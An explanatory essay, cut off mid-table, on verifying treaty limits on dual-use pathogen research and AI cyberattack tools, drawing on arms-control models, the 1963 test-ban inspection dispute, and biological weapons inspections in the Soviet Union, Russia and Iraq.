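# Verifying limits on dual-use biological research and AI-enabled cyberattack capabilities

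## What is being limited, and what verification means

Verification is how the parties to an agreement gather and analyse information to judge whether each of them is keeping its obligations. In arms control it has worked best for weapons that are large and hard to mistake for anything else, such as a missile in a silo. Laboratory experiments that make pathogens more dangerous and artificial intelligence (AI) that can break into computer systems lack these features. Both are also dual-use, meaning that the same activity, material or tool can serve peaceful and hostile purposes. To verify a treaty limit on either, a state would have to find out what the other parties were doing with tools that hospitals, drug makers, banks and software firms also need.

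### Two activities, each with a peaceful use

Gain-of-function research covers experiments that give an organism new or enhanced properties. Much of it is harmless, such as altering a bacterium so that it makes insulin. The dispute concerns experiments that could make a pathogen more transmissible, more virulent (more likely to cause severe disease) or better at evading immunity. For example, a virologist may want to know which mutations would let an animal influenza virus spread between people. Health agencies can use the answer to decide which changes to look for in wild strains, and vaccine makers can use it to decide which variants to prepare for. But the same experiment also produces a strain, or a written description of one, that a weapons programme would want.

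*The Focus and Function of BWC Verification* (Lele, Littlewood and colleagues, 2024) gives four experts' views on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), the treaty that has banned such weapons since 1975. The law distinguishes a weapons programme from legitimate research by intent, but one of the four, Matthew Shearer of Johns Hopkins University, observes that many parts of a weapons programme may look essentially identical to legitimate research.

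Software has a similar problem. Some programming errors, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things the owner never intended, such as reading other people's files. An AI model that finds vulnerabilities in code helps the owner repair them before anyone takes advantage, but an attacker who runs the same model on the same code gets the same list. Their work differs only afterwards, when the owner writes a repair and the attacker writes an exploit, a program that uses the vulnerability to get in. Even this distinction is blurred, because defenders also write exploits to prove that a vulnerability is real and to test the repair. Offensive cyber capability is the broader term for the tools, skills and access needed to enter, spy on or damage computer systems without permission.

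In both fields an observer faces ambiguity of purpose, meaning that what the observer can see is consistent with both a permitted and a forbidden aim. This is a separate difficulty from secrecy, which more access can overcome. An inspector who sees everything in a laboratory may still not know what the work is for.

### Five things a limit can forbid

A treaty can forbid possession, research, deployment, use or transfer, and each choice leaves an outsider something different to look for.

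| The limit forbids | With pathogens | With AI for cyberattack | What an outsider could observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possession | Keeping an enhanced strain | Keeping a capable model or a stock of exploits | Very little: a vial in a freezer, a file on a disk |
| Research | Running the experiments | Training or testing a model for intrusion | Staff, purchases, publications, buildings, electricity demand; the purpose stays unclear |
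| Deployment | Loading an agent into munitions, training troops to handle it | Handing the model to an attack unit, planting access in a foreign network | Military units, exercises and delivery systems; hidden access, if the victim finds it |
| Use | Releasing the agent | Breaking in | Sick people or damaged systems; the cause and the culprit may stay in doubt |
| Transfer | Shipping a strain or sending its genetic sequence | Selling a tool or publishing a model | Export and customs records for goods; little for a private digital copy |

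The use of a weapon leaves the most evidence, but only after the harm is done. Jez Littlewood, another of the experts in Lele and colleagues, would still put verifying use first. A state that expects others to detect and confirm an attack has less reason to prepare one, and Littlewood regards the ability to verify development or stockpiling as desirable but difficult. A limit on research comes early enough to prevent harm, but is hard to verify because the purpose of the research can be ambiguous. Deployment falls between research and use. Training troops with a germ weapon has no civilian counterpart, whereas the same military cyber unit may both defend and attack networks.

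The wording of a ban also affects how it can be verified. A treaty may list forbidden agents, which gives inspectors something concrete to search for but misses any agent the negotiators did not think of. Alternatively, it may use a general purpose criterion, which forbids any agent or material unless its holder has a permitted purpose. The BWC uses such a criterion, allowing work for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This kind of rule does not go out of date, but compliance depends on the holder's purpose, which is hard for an outsider to see.

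### The steps and methods of verification

*Verification for Outer Space Security* (2024), a background paper from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), divides verification into three phases: monitoring what the parties do, analysing the results technically, and judging compliance. Suppose a state reports a new building as a vaccine plant. Monitors collect satellite pictures and purchase records, and perhaps visit the site. Analysts compare the plant's capacity with the amount of vaccine it ships. If the two do not match, other governments have to decide whether the cause is a breach, a failed business or bad bookkeeping. UNIDIR describes this last phase as often a political judgement that considers more than the monitoring results.

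Experts disagree about how much the word "verification" should cover. In Lele and colleagues, Anastasia Malygina of Saint Petersburg State University reserves it for methods that all parties have agreed to and that apply equally to all of them. Littlewood would accept a process that one state, or a group of like-minded states, runs for itself. Shearer, whose definition is furthest from common usage, argues that there is too much biology to assess, so verification should check whether states have the laws, regulators and reports that a treaty requires. He would leave whether a given activity is forbidden to a separate "compliance assessment". His version is feasible, and he openly presents it as a proxy, but a government with excellent laws and a secret weapons laboratory would pass.

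Most regimes begin with declarations, in which a state formally reports its relevant sites, materials or activities. A declaration may have accidental or deliberate gaps, but it commits the state to an account that others can test. When states exchange information to reduce suspicion but have no procedure for checking it, the exchange is called a confidence-building measure.

Inspectors check the account on site. A routine inspection is a scheduled or randomly selected visit to a declared site, and it implies no accusation. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit that one state demands because it suspects another of a breach, and it may include undeclared sites. Hosts worry that inspectors will also see unrelated secrets. The usual compromise is managed access, a set of rules that lets inspectors answer a compliance question while the host protects those secrets, for instance by covering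 equipment or fixing the route through a building.

In material accounting, inspectors measure what a site holds, compare the result with the records of what went in and out, and ask about any difference. This suits uranium and plutonium, which a state must produce slowly and in bulk. It works poorly for pathogens, because a laboratory can regrow a large stock from a trace, and it fails for software, because anyone can copy it without removing anything from the original.

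Other methods do not need the monitored state's permission. Remote sensing is observation from a distance, mostly by satellite. States call the monitoring systems they operate for themselves "national technical means", a phrase that SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, traces to the 1972 treaty limiting defences against ballistic missiles. Intelligence services also use spies and intercepted communications, which can reveal a hidden programme. But a government that discloses its evidence may lose the source, and states without such services have to take the claim on trust. Open-source monitoring uses public material such as patents, trade data, job advertisements and social media. UNIDIR warns that this material is plentiful for some countries and scarce for others, and that the people who collect it have their own biases.

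Satellites made the major missile treaties of the Cold War possible, but they did far less for limits on biological weapons. Chayes (2021), in *Arms Control and Verification*, recalls that remote technology was known to be inadequate for biological and chemical weapons, and that any technology able to analyse a laboratory's contents required more cooperation than existed. Verifying limits on these weapons requires on-site inspections, which most governments resist.

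### Why states refuse access

A state may resist inspection even if it is not cheating. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, observe that arming is expensive, and that two rivals who both held back could end up in the same relative position with money to spare. They find the usual explanation for why rivals arm anyway, fear of cheating, incomplete, because a state could remove that fear by opening its territory to inspectors. They ask why states so seldom do.

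Their model has one state that may arm in secret and another that watches. In each period an attempt to arm costs *k* and succeeds with probability *λ*. The watching state detects an attempt with probability *τ*. If the deal holds, the two states share a surplus *S*, the value they save by avoiding an arms race or a war. The arming state expects *W* if it gets the weapon and *V* if the deal collapses, and *δ* discounts the future. The arming state will keep the deal only if

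δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The left side is the reward that a cheat stands to lose, weighted by the chance of exposure. A cheat is exposed if the attempt succeeds and everyone learns of the new weapon, or if it fails and the monitors notice. The right side is the temptation to cheat, which is the expected gain from the weapon minus the cost of trying for it. A more decisive weapon raises the right side, so *τ* has to rise with it. Every deal therefore requires a minimum chance of detection.

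There is also a limit to how much openness a state will accept. Inspectors who come to look for one weapon may learn where other forces are, how well they work and how to attack them. Past a certain point, the inspecting state gains more by exploiting this knowledge than by keeping the deal, and the other state, foreseeing this, refuses to open up that far. A deal is possible only if verifying compliance requires no more openness than the inspected state will accept. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off. Their model implies that if monitoring revealed only whether a state was complying, a deal would always be available, however strong the temptation to cheat.

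The talks between the two world wars fit the model well. Britain, the United States and other naval powers limited battleships without any inspections, because each ship took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow its construction. They reached no such limits on aircraft. Factories could switch from civil to military production, so only inspectors could have verified compliance, and Britain feared that inspectors would discover how far its stocks of war material had run down.

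The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles eased the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Early in the talks, the United States proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere", then concluded that it could not accept them on its own soil. The negotiators later settled on narrower access, such as a sensor at a missile plant that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

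It is debatable how much this evidence proves. The arms races that Coe and Vaynman study account for about 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries. This shows that the trade-off arose in important cases, but not that it decided every outcome. Earlier scholars blame domestic politics for failed deals. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks can block a deal only because the trade-off keeps inspections too weak to satisfy them. The test-ban dispute of 1963, described below, suggests that this reply is too simple.

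The choice of limit also affects where inspectors must go and what they must look for. To verify a ban on producing fissile material for nuclear weapons, they would inspect a small number of large plants. If the ban were instead on turning existing material into bombs, they would have to search many military bases for a small activity that resembles ordinary explosives testing.

### How pathogens and software compare with other technologies

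Jane Vaynman and the political scientist Tristan Volpe have since asked which properties of a technology make the trade-off severe. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, discusses the two variables they propose. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. Integration is how widely the technology spreads through the armed forces and the civilian economy. When distinguishability is low, inspectors must see more before they can judge whether a use is military, and when integration is high, whatever they see will expose more secrets unrelated to the treaty.

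Agreement on limits is hardest when a technology is widely used and its military uses are difficult to distinguish from its civilian ones. Navies use warships throughout their work, but warships are easy to tell from freighters, so states could verify limits on them from afar. A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, but the nuclear industry is small and set apart, so inspectors who tour it learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. States have accepted intrusive nuclear inspections partly for that reason.

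Civilian and military work with pathogens is hard to tell apart. The agents are microscopic, the equipment is standard, and conversion from one use to the other can be quick. Daley gives the example of a fermenter, a tank for growing microbes, which may produce beer, vaccines or a biological agent. Armies have only a narrow use for biological weapons, but related technology is used throughout medicine, farming and food production, where inspectors could learn valuable trade secrets. Under these conditions, states managed to agree on the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), which has no inspection system.

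Limits on software are probably harder to verify on both counts. Software has no physical features to detect, and the same tool can test a defender's own network or attack someone else's. It also runs inside almost every weapon, bank and hospital, so an inspector with access to a state's code could learn about far more than its hacking. Biological work at least leaves physical traces. In Lele and colleagues, Malygina suggests watching for unusual engineering in laboratories and for the amount and type of protective equipment that a site buys, since dangerous agents also endanger the people who handle them. A vaccine laboratory needs much of the same equipment, so these purchases can help an inspector decide where to look but are weak evidence of what the work is for.

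These positions can change. In the early 1960s, American analysts struggled to tell Soviet space rockets from missiles because both used the same boosters and launch sites. The problem had largely gone a decade later, when the missiles stood in buried silos and the space rockets were larger and flew from well-known centres. Negotiators can also choose to limit a small, visible part of a large field, such as experiments on a short list of pathogens in high-containment laboratories, which are a tiny share of biology. For AI, they could limit compute, the processing work used to train or run a model. Compute needs large data centres and might allow attestation, in which hardware or software produces a cryptographically signed record of what it has run.

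### How much is enough: the test-ban dispute of 1963

No method detects everything, so the parties must agree on how much doubt they will accept. In the early 1960s, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union disagreed over this while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments that record ground movement could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the Western side wanted teams to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The dispute was over how many visits to allow each year. Time's *Test Ban Chronology* records that the Soviet Union proposed three in August 1960, while the United States suggested 20. The Soviet Union withdrew its proposal in November 1961, then offered two or three visits the following winter. By February 1963, the United States had lowered its figure to seven.

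Neither figure came from a laboratory. The State Department's *Memorandum for the File* (1963), which CIA director John McCone wrote that February, gives official American policy as ten inspections a year and adds that William Foster, the head of the US disarmament agency, thought six acceptable. Twelve days after the conversation recorded there, Defence Secretary Robert McNamara told the president that "6 or 8 to 10" would suffice, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963).

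Soviet diplomats did not claim to have calculated the number of inspections they offered. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, January 22* (1963) records a meeting between Soviet, British and American negotiators in which Semyon Tsarapkin explained that his government opposed even one inspection in principle. He said it had offered two or three as a gesture of good will, to help Washington with its difficulties at home. His colleague Nikolai Fedorenko called this a political approach.

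Science did narrow the range. Foster expected 40 to 50 unidentified tremors a year in the Soviet Union and thought that intelligence might explain as many as half. Suppose that 25 remained, that inspectors chose among them at random, and that a visit always settled the matter. If one of the 25 was a secret test, three visits would have a 12 per cent chance of finding it, and seven visits a 28 per cent chance. If five were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 50 per cent with three visits, 84 per cent with seven, and 94 per cent with ten. Each additional visit increases the chance of detection, but the arithmetic does not establish what chance is adequate. That depends on how much harm one undetected test would do, and on whether a government that faced even odds of exposure would take the risk. Foster's staff thought that the Soviet Union could conduct one or a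 few tests undetected, but not a meaningful series. McCone believed that a careful series would escape detection under the same system.

The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* reports that Khrushchev often maintained that more than three inspections would amount to spying. This is an example of the trade-off between transparency and security, but it explains the refusal of all inspections better than it explains the gap between three and seven. In *Letter from Macmillan to President Kennedy, March 16*, the British prime minister argued that once Moscow had accepted three, it was hard to claim that four, five, six or seven would endanger its security. Domestic opinion, pride and confusion over an earlier conversation all helped prevent the two sides from agreeing on a number. That conversation took place without an interpreter. An American negotiator said he had mentioned eight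 to ten inspections, while the Soviet side insisted that he had said two to four.

The number of inspections may have been the wrong thing to fight over. Foster told the Soviet delegation that a quota was worth little if conditions on the ground prevented the inspections from taking place, and he repeatedly asked how they would work. Tsarapkin wanted to settle the quota first and accused the Americans of dragging the talks into a "technical jungle". In July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew the offer of inspections. The treaty that followed banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but not underground tests, the only kind that would have required on-site inspections.

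Daley concludes that each number was a political judgement about how much remaining uncertainty a government should accept. *The politics of verification*, a 1993 article on later talks about test limits, is harsher, accusing opponents of a test ban of misrepresenting the uncertainties in American monitoring and then treating them as a fatal flaw. The doubts expressed in 1963 were more honest, since British scientists could not identify every tremor even above magnitude 4. But people who oppose an agreement for other reasons can still use real doubt, because no amount of monitoring eliminates it.

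### False alarms and ambiguity of purpose

Seismologists monitoring nuclear tests had a few dozen suspicious events to examine each year. A regime for laboratories would have to cover a whole industry, and because nearly all of that industry's work is innocent, even a good check could produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a country has 1,000 laboratories, five of which do illicit work, and inspectors have a check that flags 90 per cent of illicit laboratories and wrongly flags 10 per cent of innocent ones. On average, the check would flag 4.5 of the five illicit laboratories and 99.5 of the 995 innocent ones. Only 4.3 per cent of the 104 flagged laboratories would be illicit, so an accusation against any one of them would almost certainly be false.

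Inspectors can raise the share of flagged sites that are guilty by running a second check of the same quality on the 104 flagged sites. If its errors are independent of the first check's, it flags 4.05 guilty sites and 9.95 innocent ones, and the guilty share rises to about 29 per cent. A third check would raise it to about 79 per cent. Each round multiplies the odds that a flagged site is guilty by nine, because it flags 90 per cent of guilty sites and 10 per cent of innocent ones. But each round also misses some guilty sites, and after two rounds the inspectors have missed almost one of the five.

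Combining checks relies on their errors being independent, and they are less independent when the same activity can serve a legitimate or a prohibited purpose. If one check looks for purchases of protective equipment and another for work on dangerous pathogens, an honest vaccine laboratory will trigger both for the same innocent reason, so the second check only repeats what the first one found.

| Checks applied | Guilty sites flagged | Innocent sites flagged | Guilty share |
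|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 4.5 | 99.5 | 4.3% |
| Two, with independent errors | 4.05 | 9.95 | 29% |
| Two, where half the innocent sites from the first round trigger the second | 4.05 | 49.75 | 7.5% |
| Two, where all of them do | 4.05 | 99.5 | 3.9% |

A single cover story can also defeat both checks. Inspectors who worry about missed cases might investigate any laboratory that either check flags. If each check misses one guilty site in ten and their errors are independent, the two together miss only one in a hundred. But a weapons laboratory inside a real vaccine programme can explain its equipment, pathogens and staff as part of the vaccine work. If that explanation satisfies the first inspector, it will probably satisfy the second, and the two checks together will still miss about one guilty site in ten. Similarly, a firm hired to test clients' networks by attacking them has legitimate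 reasons to own exploits and generate traffic that looks like intrusion. It triggers both checks, and an attacker can pose as such a firm to explain the same evidence.

Coe and Vaynman leave false alarms out of their main model but note that a deal becomes harder to sustain as false alarms become more likely, because a state that may be punished even when it complies has less reason to comply. A better second check would have to look for evidence that the innocent explanation does not cover, such as who ordered the work, what the staff say in private interviews, or whether anyone is developing a means of delivery. This evidence is in the files and offices that a government is least willing to open.

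## Inspecting suspected biological weapons programmes: the Soviet Union and Iraq

In the 1990s, foreign inspectors visited two countries that had hidden biological weapons programmes behind civilian work. American and British teams entered Soviet, and later Russian, laboratories with the host government's consent. The inspectors in Iraq worked for a United Nations commission, under terms that the Security Council imposed after Iraq lost the 1991 Gulf War. Both groups found good evidence that a weapons programme had existed, but neither could confirm that it had ended.

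### Biopreparat and the Sverdlovsk outbreak

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in 1972 and, with the United States and Britain, became one of its depositaries, the governments that keep the treaty's official papers. A year later it set up Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation under the health ministry. *The Trilateral Agreement* (David Kelly, 2002) describes Biopreparat as a cover for researching, developing and producing biological weapons. Kelly, a British microbiologist and government adviser, took part in all the visits between the three countries. The governments were still keeping the visiting teams' reports secret when he wrote, so the public record largely reflects one side's view.

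In April 1979, a weapons plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, accidentally released anthrax spores, and more than 60 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. This was possible, since anthrax infects livestock and people can catch it from meat, and foreign governments had no right to visit the city and check. American and Russian scientists mapped where the victims had been only in the early 1990s, and found that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Kelly recalls that the outbreak alerted Western governments to a Soviet programme but led to no concerted international response.

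American and British intelligence services had collected a good deal of evidence by the mid-1980s. According to *Russia Commits to End Biological Weapons Program* (Dybvik, 1992), the United States had accused the Soviet Union in annual reports to Congress since 1984. But the matter reached the heads of government only after Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in October 1989. According to CISSM (2013), a research centre at the University of Maryland, Pasechnik had directed one of Biopreparat's four main research institutes, so he could explain what the work there was for. President George Bush and Prime Minister Margaret Thatcher took his information directly to the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

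### The visits of 1991

In 1990, Gorbachev invited the two governments to visit Biopreparat sites. Diplomats first had to settle which sites the team would see, how long it would stay, how large it would be and which vaccinations its members would need. Kelly believes that Soviet officials used the delay to clean up the sites and prepare cover stories.

The joint team visited four institutes in January 1991, all of which Pasechnik knew well. At Obolensk, the hosts cited quarantine rules to keep the visitors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers. At Koltsova, technical staff said they were researching smallpox. Senior officials then contradicted them but could not explain why the virus was there. At Pasechnik's old institute in Leningrad, officials described test chambers as agricultural equipment and said the grinding machines were for salt.

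Each of these explanations was plausible. The visitors had little besides Pasechnik's account to check them against, because they could not examine documents and the two sides disagreed over taking samples. A second defector, Kanatjan Alibekov, left in the autumn of 1992 and became known as Ken Alibek. He had been Biopreparat's deputy director and was on the Soviet side during the visits. He supported the visitors' suspicions, confirming that their hosts had deceived them.

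The Soviet government had by then demanded visits of its own. In December 1991, a Soviet team toured four American sites, three of which had contributed to the offensive programme that the United States ended in 1969. The team saw old storage bunkers, fermenters and derelict lines for filling weapons, and claimed that the United States had kept a capability in reserve. Kelly dismisses this claim as an obvious attempt to match the Western accusations, and the equipment was in poor condition. But like the Western inspectors, the Soviet visitors saw equipment suitable for weapons and heard from their hosts that nobody used it for that purpose.

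### The trilateral statement of 1992

The Soviet Union dissolved that month, and the new Russian government was more forthcoming. In April 1992, President Boris Yeltsin decreed that biological programmes in breach of the treaty were illegal. In September, officials from the three countries met in Moscow, where, according to American officials, the Russians confirmed for the first time that an offensive programme had existed. The meeting led to a joint statement, often called the Trilateral Agreement. The US State Department's *US, UK, Russia to Extend Cooperation in BW Control* (1992) contains the text, which records Russian assurances that offensive research had stopped and that the number of staff in military biological programmes had fallen by half. A senior American official told reporters that Washington did not accept every Russian claim, and he doubted that the Russians at the table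 knew everything that had happened over 20 years.

In the statement, Russia agreed to visits to "any non-military biological site at any time", with unrestricted access, sampling, interviews and recording, as long as the visitors respected commercial secrets. For military sites, the three governments agreed only to set up a working group to discuss visits, although the military part of the programme was the more important one. According to Kelly, Biopreparat was at the edge of the programme, supplying the military with expertise and technology and giving the programme an appearance of respectability.

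The first test of the statement was a Russian inquiry into Pasechnik's former institute in November 1992. Yeltsin had ordered the inquiry, and senior Russian academics sat on the commission, but the American and British observers asked the questions while the Russians watched. The commission concluded that the institute was doing nothing improper. The observers left frustrated by what they saw as a superficial inquiry and by the work still going on at the institute.

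In May 1993, the three governments agreed on detailed procedures, which included managed access and limited the use of cameras, tape recorders and samples. Visitors would give 24 hours' notice, which in practice often meant announcing on a Friday where they would go on Monday. British and American officials then visited four Russian facilities, Pokrov and Berdsk on the first trip and Omutninsk and Obolensk on the second. The trips took place on 5–16 October 1993 and 10–21 January 1994, according to Hansard, the record of the British parliament.

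The visitors and the Russian side soon disagreed over what counted as a site. At Berdsk and Omutninsk, the visitors were also worried about other organisations on the same grounds. The Russian side defined a site by its legal owner, so the team could enter those organisations' buildings only by giving up a visit somewhere else. This problem can arise under any agreement that limits the number of inspections, because the host can divide a single complex into several sites on paper.

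Even so, the visitors to Pokrov, Berdsk and Omutninsk saw large production areas in buildings hardened against attack, chambers for testing airborne agents, and space for weapons-filling lines. Containment, the barriers that keep microbes inside, was higher than the current work required. All this dated from after 1975, when the BWC came into force. Kelly considers it good confirmation of Pasechnik's account, though not a "smoking gun". The evidence also concerned the past more than the present. The hosts at Obolensk had dismantled some equipment, and other plants had changed their use, but Kelly could not tell how much of this was due to the visits, because Russia's economy was collapsing and some institutes had turned to civilian work for the money.

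### The return visits and the end of the process

The statement had promised Russia visits to American and British facilities "on the same basis". In early 1994 the Russian team chose a government animal disease laboratory on Plum Island, New York, two sites belonging to the drug company Pfizer, and the firm Evans Medical in Liverpool.

One of the Pfizer sites, at Vigo in Indiana, had been an anthrax plant in the Second World War. The visitors found equipment from the 1940s there in a dilapidated building. The other was a working site in Groton, Connecticut. Pfizer feared for its trade secrets at both sites and agreed to the visits only after Vice-President Al Gore intervened personally. Kelly thought the visits probably did not harm the company's commercial interests. But they alarmed the whole American drug industry, and he listed this reaction among the reasons the United States rejected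 a treaty-wide inspection system in 2001. *Back to the Future for Verification in the Biological Disarmament Regime?* (Revill, Borrie and Lennane, 2022) also mentions the industry's fear of losing secrets and the US government's wish to protect its own work on biological defence.

The visit to Evans Medical went more smoothly. The company had packaged anthrax vaccine, made by another agency, for British troops in the Gulf War, but the Russians suspected it of making anthrax. Advisers from the foreign and defence ministries helped the firm prepare, and by Kelly's account it handled requests for access comfortably and showed that it had never done forbidden work. Managed access suited a host that wanted to convince its visitors, but in Russia, where the visitors already distrusted the official explanations, each refusal of access made them more suspicious.

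After the visits, the three governments tried to agree on rules for further ones. Russia wanted a two-day limit, a narrow definition of a site and objectives that both sides had approved in advance. The United States and Britain gave confidential accounts of their own past weapons programmes in April 1994. Russia did not reciprocate until October, and its presentation fell well short of what the other two expected. More disputes followed in 1995, including one over access to sites in other countries, among them the former Soviet republics. The talks ended with a letter from the Russian foreign minister in April 1996, which the American secretary of state never answered.

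The visitors never entered a military site. Russia may have refused access because it was hiding weapons work or because it feared that the visitors would learn about its legitimate defences, which would fit Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. The refusal alone does not show which. Kelly attributes much of the breakdown to this refusal and to Russia's failure to give a full account of the past. He also regrets that the United States and Britain accepted reciprocity so readily, because it shifted attention away from Russia. Both governments had other business with Moscow in the mid-1990s that was more likely to succeed, and political interest faded.

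Public pressure could not revive it because the findings were secret. When a member of the British parliament asked about Russia's programme in April 1994, a defence minister replied that the agreement allowed the governments to exchange information only in confidence (Hansard, 1994). Eight years later, Western experts still disagreed about whether the programme was running, dormant or beyond revival.

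### Iraq: inspection by order of the Security Council

Several members of the visiting teams, including Kelly, also worked in Iraq, where inspectors had far greater powers. In April 1991, the Security Council required Iraq to give up its biological, chemical and nuclear weapons and its longer-range missiles. It created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to carry out the biological, chemical and missile work. In its last full report, the *Letter dated 27 January 1999 from the Permanent Representatives of the Netherlands* (1999), UNSCOM described a system in which Iraq had to disclose everything, and inspectors would check the disclosure and then supervise the destruction of whatever was forbidden. Because Iraq had the duty to explain, inspectors did not have to prove that it was hiding something.

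| | Soviet Union and Russia | Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | An invitation in 1990, a joint statement in 1992 | Security Council resolutions from 1991 |
| Sites open to inspectors | Non-military sites, a few at a time | Any site the inspectors chose, including military ones |
| Records | A promise to clarify past work | A legal duty to hand them over |
| Return visits | Yes | No |
| Cost of refusing | Strained relations | Continued sanctions and an oil embargo |

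Despite these powers, Iraq maintained for four years that it had only had a small programme of military research, in which ten people at a single site wrote ten papers between 1986 and 1990. The real programme was small enough to hide. In its historical *Compendium*, UNMOVIC, the UN body that later replaced UNSCOM, estimates that the programme probably cost tens of millions of dollars, compared with hundreds of millions each for chemical weapons and missiles, and judges it the most secret of Iraq's weapons programmes.

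### The growth media

UNSCOM made its breakthrough with trade records. In the autumn of 1994, it reviewed everything it knew about Iraq's biological programme. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the British investigation into the 2003 war, this review included an attempt at a material balance of equipment and growth media. Growth media are the nutrients on which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals normally buy small amounts to identify infections, so the inspectors had to ask how much Iraq had bought and whether its hospitals could have used that much.

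In April 1995, UNSCOM reported that an Iraqi state import agency had bought nearly 39 tonnes of growth media in 1988, supposedly for the health ministry (United Nations, 1995). By Iraq's own figures, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year. The manufacturer guaranteed the media for only four or five years, so the hospitals could have used at most one tonne before the rest expired. *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq*, published on The Trench, a website on chemical and biological disarmament, gives a total of 42 tonnes for all imports before 1991.

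Iraq called the purchase a one-off mistake. But other details also fitted large-scale production better than hospital use:

- The media came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. Hospitals normally buy packages of a kilogram or less, because the product spoils quickly once somebody opens it.
- The agency had bought only a few kinds of media, and these did not include the ones that hospitals used most.
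- The health ministry continued to buy small packages through its own import office. In one case it ordered a few kilograms of two kinds of media months after the state agency had bought more than two tonnes of them.
- Inspectors found evidence of further purchases in 1989 and 1990, so the supposed mistake had happened more than once.

UNSCOM found about 22 of the 39 tonnes of growth media in storage. Iraq said it had sent the missing 17 tonnes to provincial hospitals in 1989, and that rioters had destroyed them, along with the paperwork, after the Gulf War. It had apparently sent none to regions that escaped the riots, such as Baghdad. It also had not resupplied the hospitals that lost their stock, although it still had tonnes of the same media in good condition. Iraq produced documents for the deliveries but later admitted it had "recreated" them.

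By 1995, according to the United Nations (2003), inspectors had evidence besides the missing nutrients, because Iraq's former suppliers had told them about purchases of equipment as well as media. The state agency had bought machines for filling containers and a dryer better suited to making a weapon than to the pesticide project that Iraq described. A potential supplier confirmed that the agency had also tried to order strains of anthrax known to suit biological warfare, which Iraq flatly denied.

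UNSCOM concluded only that there was "a high risk" that Iraq had bought the goods, and used some of them, to produce biological agents. It did not claim to have found a weapon. Unlike the teams in Russia, the inspectors reached their conclusion without a defector from inside the programme. Their evidence came largely from foreign companies, whose records Iraq could not alter.

### Al Hakam

The inspectors suspected that much of the media had gone to a plant called Al Hakam. Iraq said it had built the plant to make animal feed from microbes and that the plant had never had another purpose. Making such feed does involve growing microbes in large tanks, so the tanks themselves were consistent with Iraq's explanation.

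Other features were harder to explain. The original design included expensive safety measures unnecessary for making animal feed, among them a system that filtered the air entering and leaving the animal house. Iraq said the filters would stop animal diseases from spreading. When inspectors asked for the ventilation plan of the laboratory building, Iraq said it had lost that page. The plant's layout and security resembled those of a military site. Iraq described Al Hakam as one of the largest feed plants of its kind in the world, but could show no public announcement of it, and no foreign contractor had visited. Iraq had also given a false destination when it bought a fermenter for the plant.

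By early 1995, UNSCOM had 16 cameras at Al Hakam. They could record what the plant was doing at the time, but the dispute was about its original purpose. Innocent work at the plant did not settle the question either. Several sources told the Iraq Survey Group (2004), the American-led team that searched the country after the 2003 invasion, that a pesticide project at Al Hakam between 1991 and 1996 was a cover for keeping the plant's equipment and skills.

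### The admissions of 1995 and the defection

Iraq changed its account twice in the summer of 1995, as UNSCOM described that October in the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995). The order of events shows how much the defection contributed.

On 1 July, five weeks before anyone defected, Iraqi officials first admitted to UNSCOM's chairman, Rolf Ekéus, that the country had run an offensive programme and had produced large quantities of two agents at Al Hakam. They denied ever putting an agent into a weapon. The evidence about growth media had made Iraq's earlier account very hard to defend, but it had not been enough to end the stalemate, which continued after the April report. Iraq agreed to discuss the subject only when it saw a prospect of relief from sanctions, and it had openly linked the two.

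UNSCOM also doubted the new account, and strongly suspected that Iraq had adjusted its agent production figures to explain the missing media. Iraq nevertheless submitted the figures as its full and final disclosure on 4 August, while threatening to end all cooperation if the Security Council did not move towards lifting sanctions by the end of the month.

On 7 August, Hussein Kamel, the general who had long overseen the weapons programmes, left Baghdad for Jordan. Iraq withdrew its threat within a week. On 17 August, it told Ekéus that its disclosure of two weeks earlier was no longer valid, and that it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents. Three days later, UNSCOM obtained a large cache of documents. Iraqi officials claimed that Kamel had hidden all this from Iraq's leaders.

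Ekéus did not interview Kamel until 22 August, after Iraq had made its largest admission. The government presumably expected him to talk and chose to speak first. Pasechnik had told foreign governments what to look for, whereas Kamel's departure alone made Iraq's story too risky to maintain.

The UNSCOM/IAEA *Note for the File* (1995) records Kamel confirming in the interview that Iraq had filled weapons with biological agents. Asked whether Iraq had destroyed the weapons and agents, he replied that "nothing remained", a claim that received less attention at the time than his defection. He was confused about the dates, first placing the destruction after the inspectors' arrival and then before it. The inspectors could not simply take his word, since a defector who is reliable on one subject may be unreliable on another.

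### What became of the missing media

In 1996, UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam and the destruction of 22 tonnes of growth media. By then the inspectors knew that Iraq had made biological weapons, but they needed to find out whether it still had any.

Iraq said that it had secretly destroyed them all in the summer of 1991, although the Security Council had ordered it to destroy them under international supervision. It said that the order had been given orally and that nobody could recall the exact dates. The inspectors had good reason for doubt, because Iraq had already made a false claim about secret destruction. It had reported destroying 89 missiles in 1991, when the true number was 83, to conceal that it was building missile engines itself.

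UNSCOM tried again to balance the accounts. Iraq's figures for the four main kinds of media add up as follows.

| Entry in Iraq's account | Kilograms | UNSCOM's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Acquired | 32,160 | Too low by at least 600 kg |
| Used to make biological agents | 13,213 | Estimates based on other estimates |
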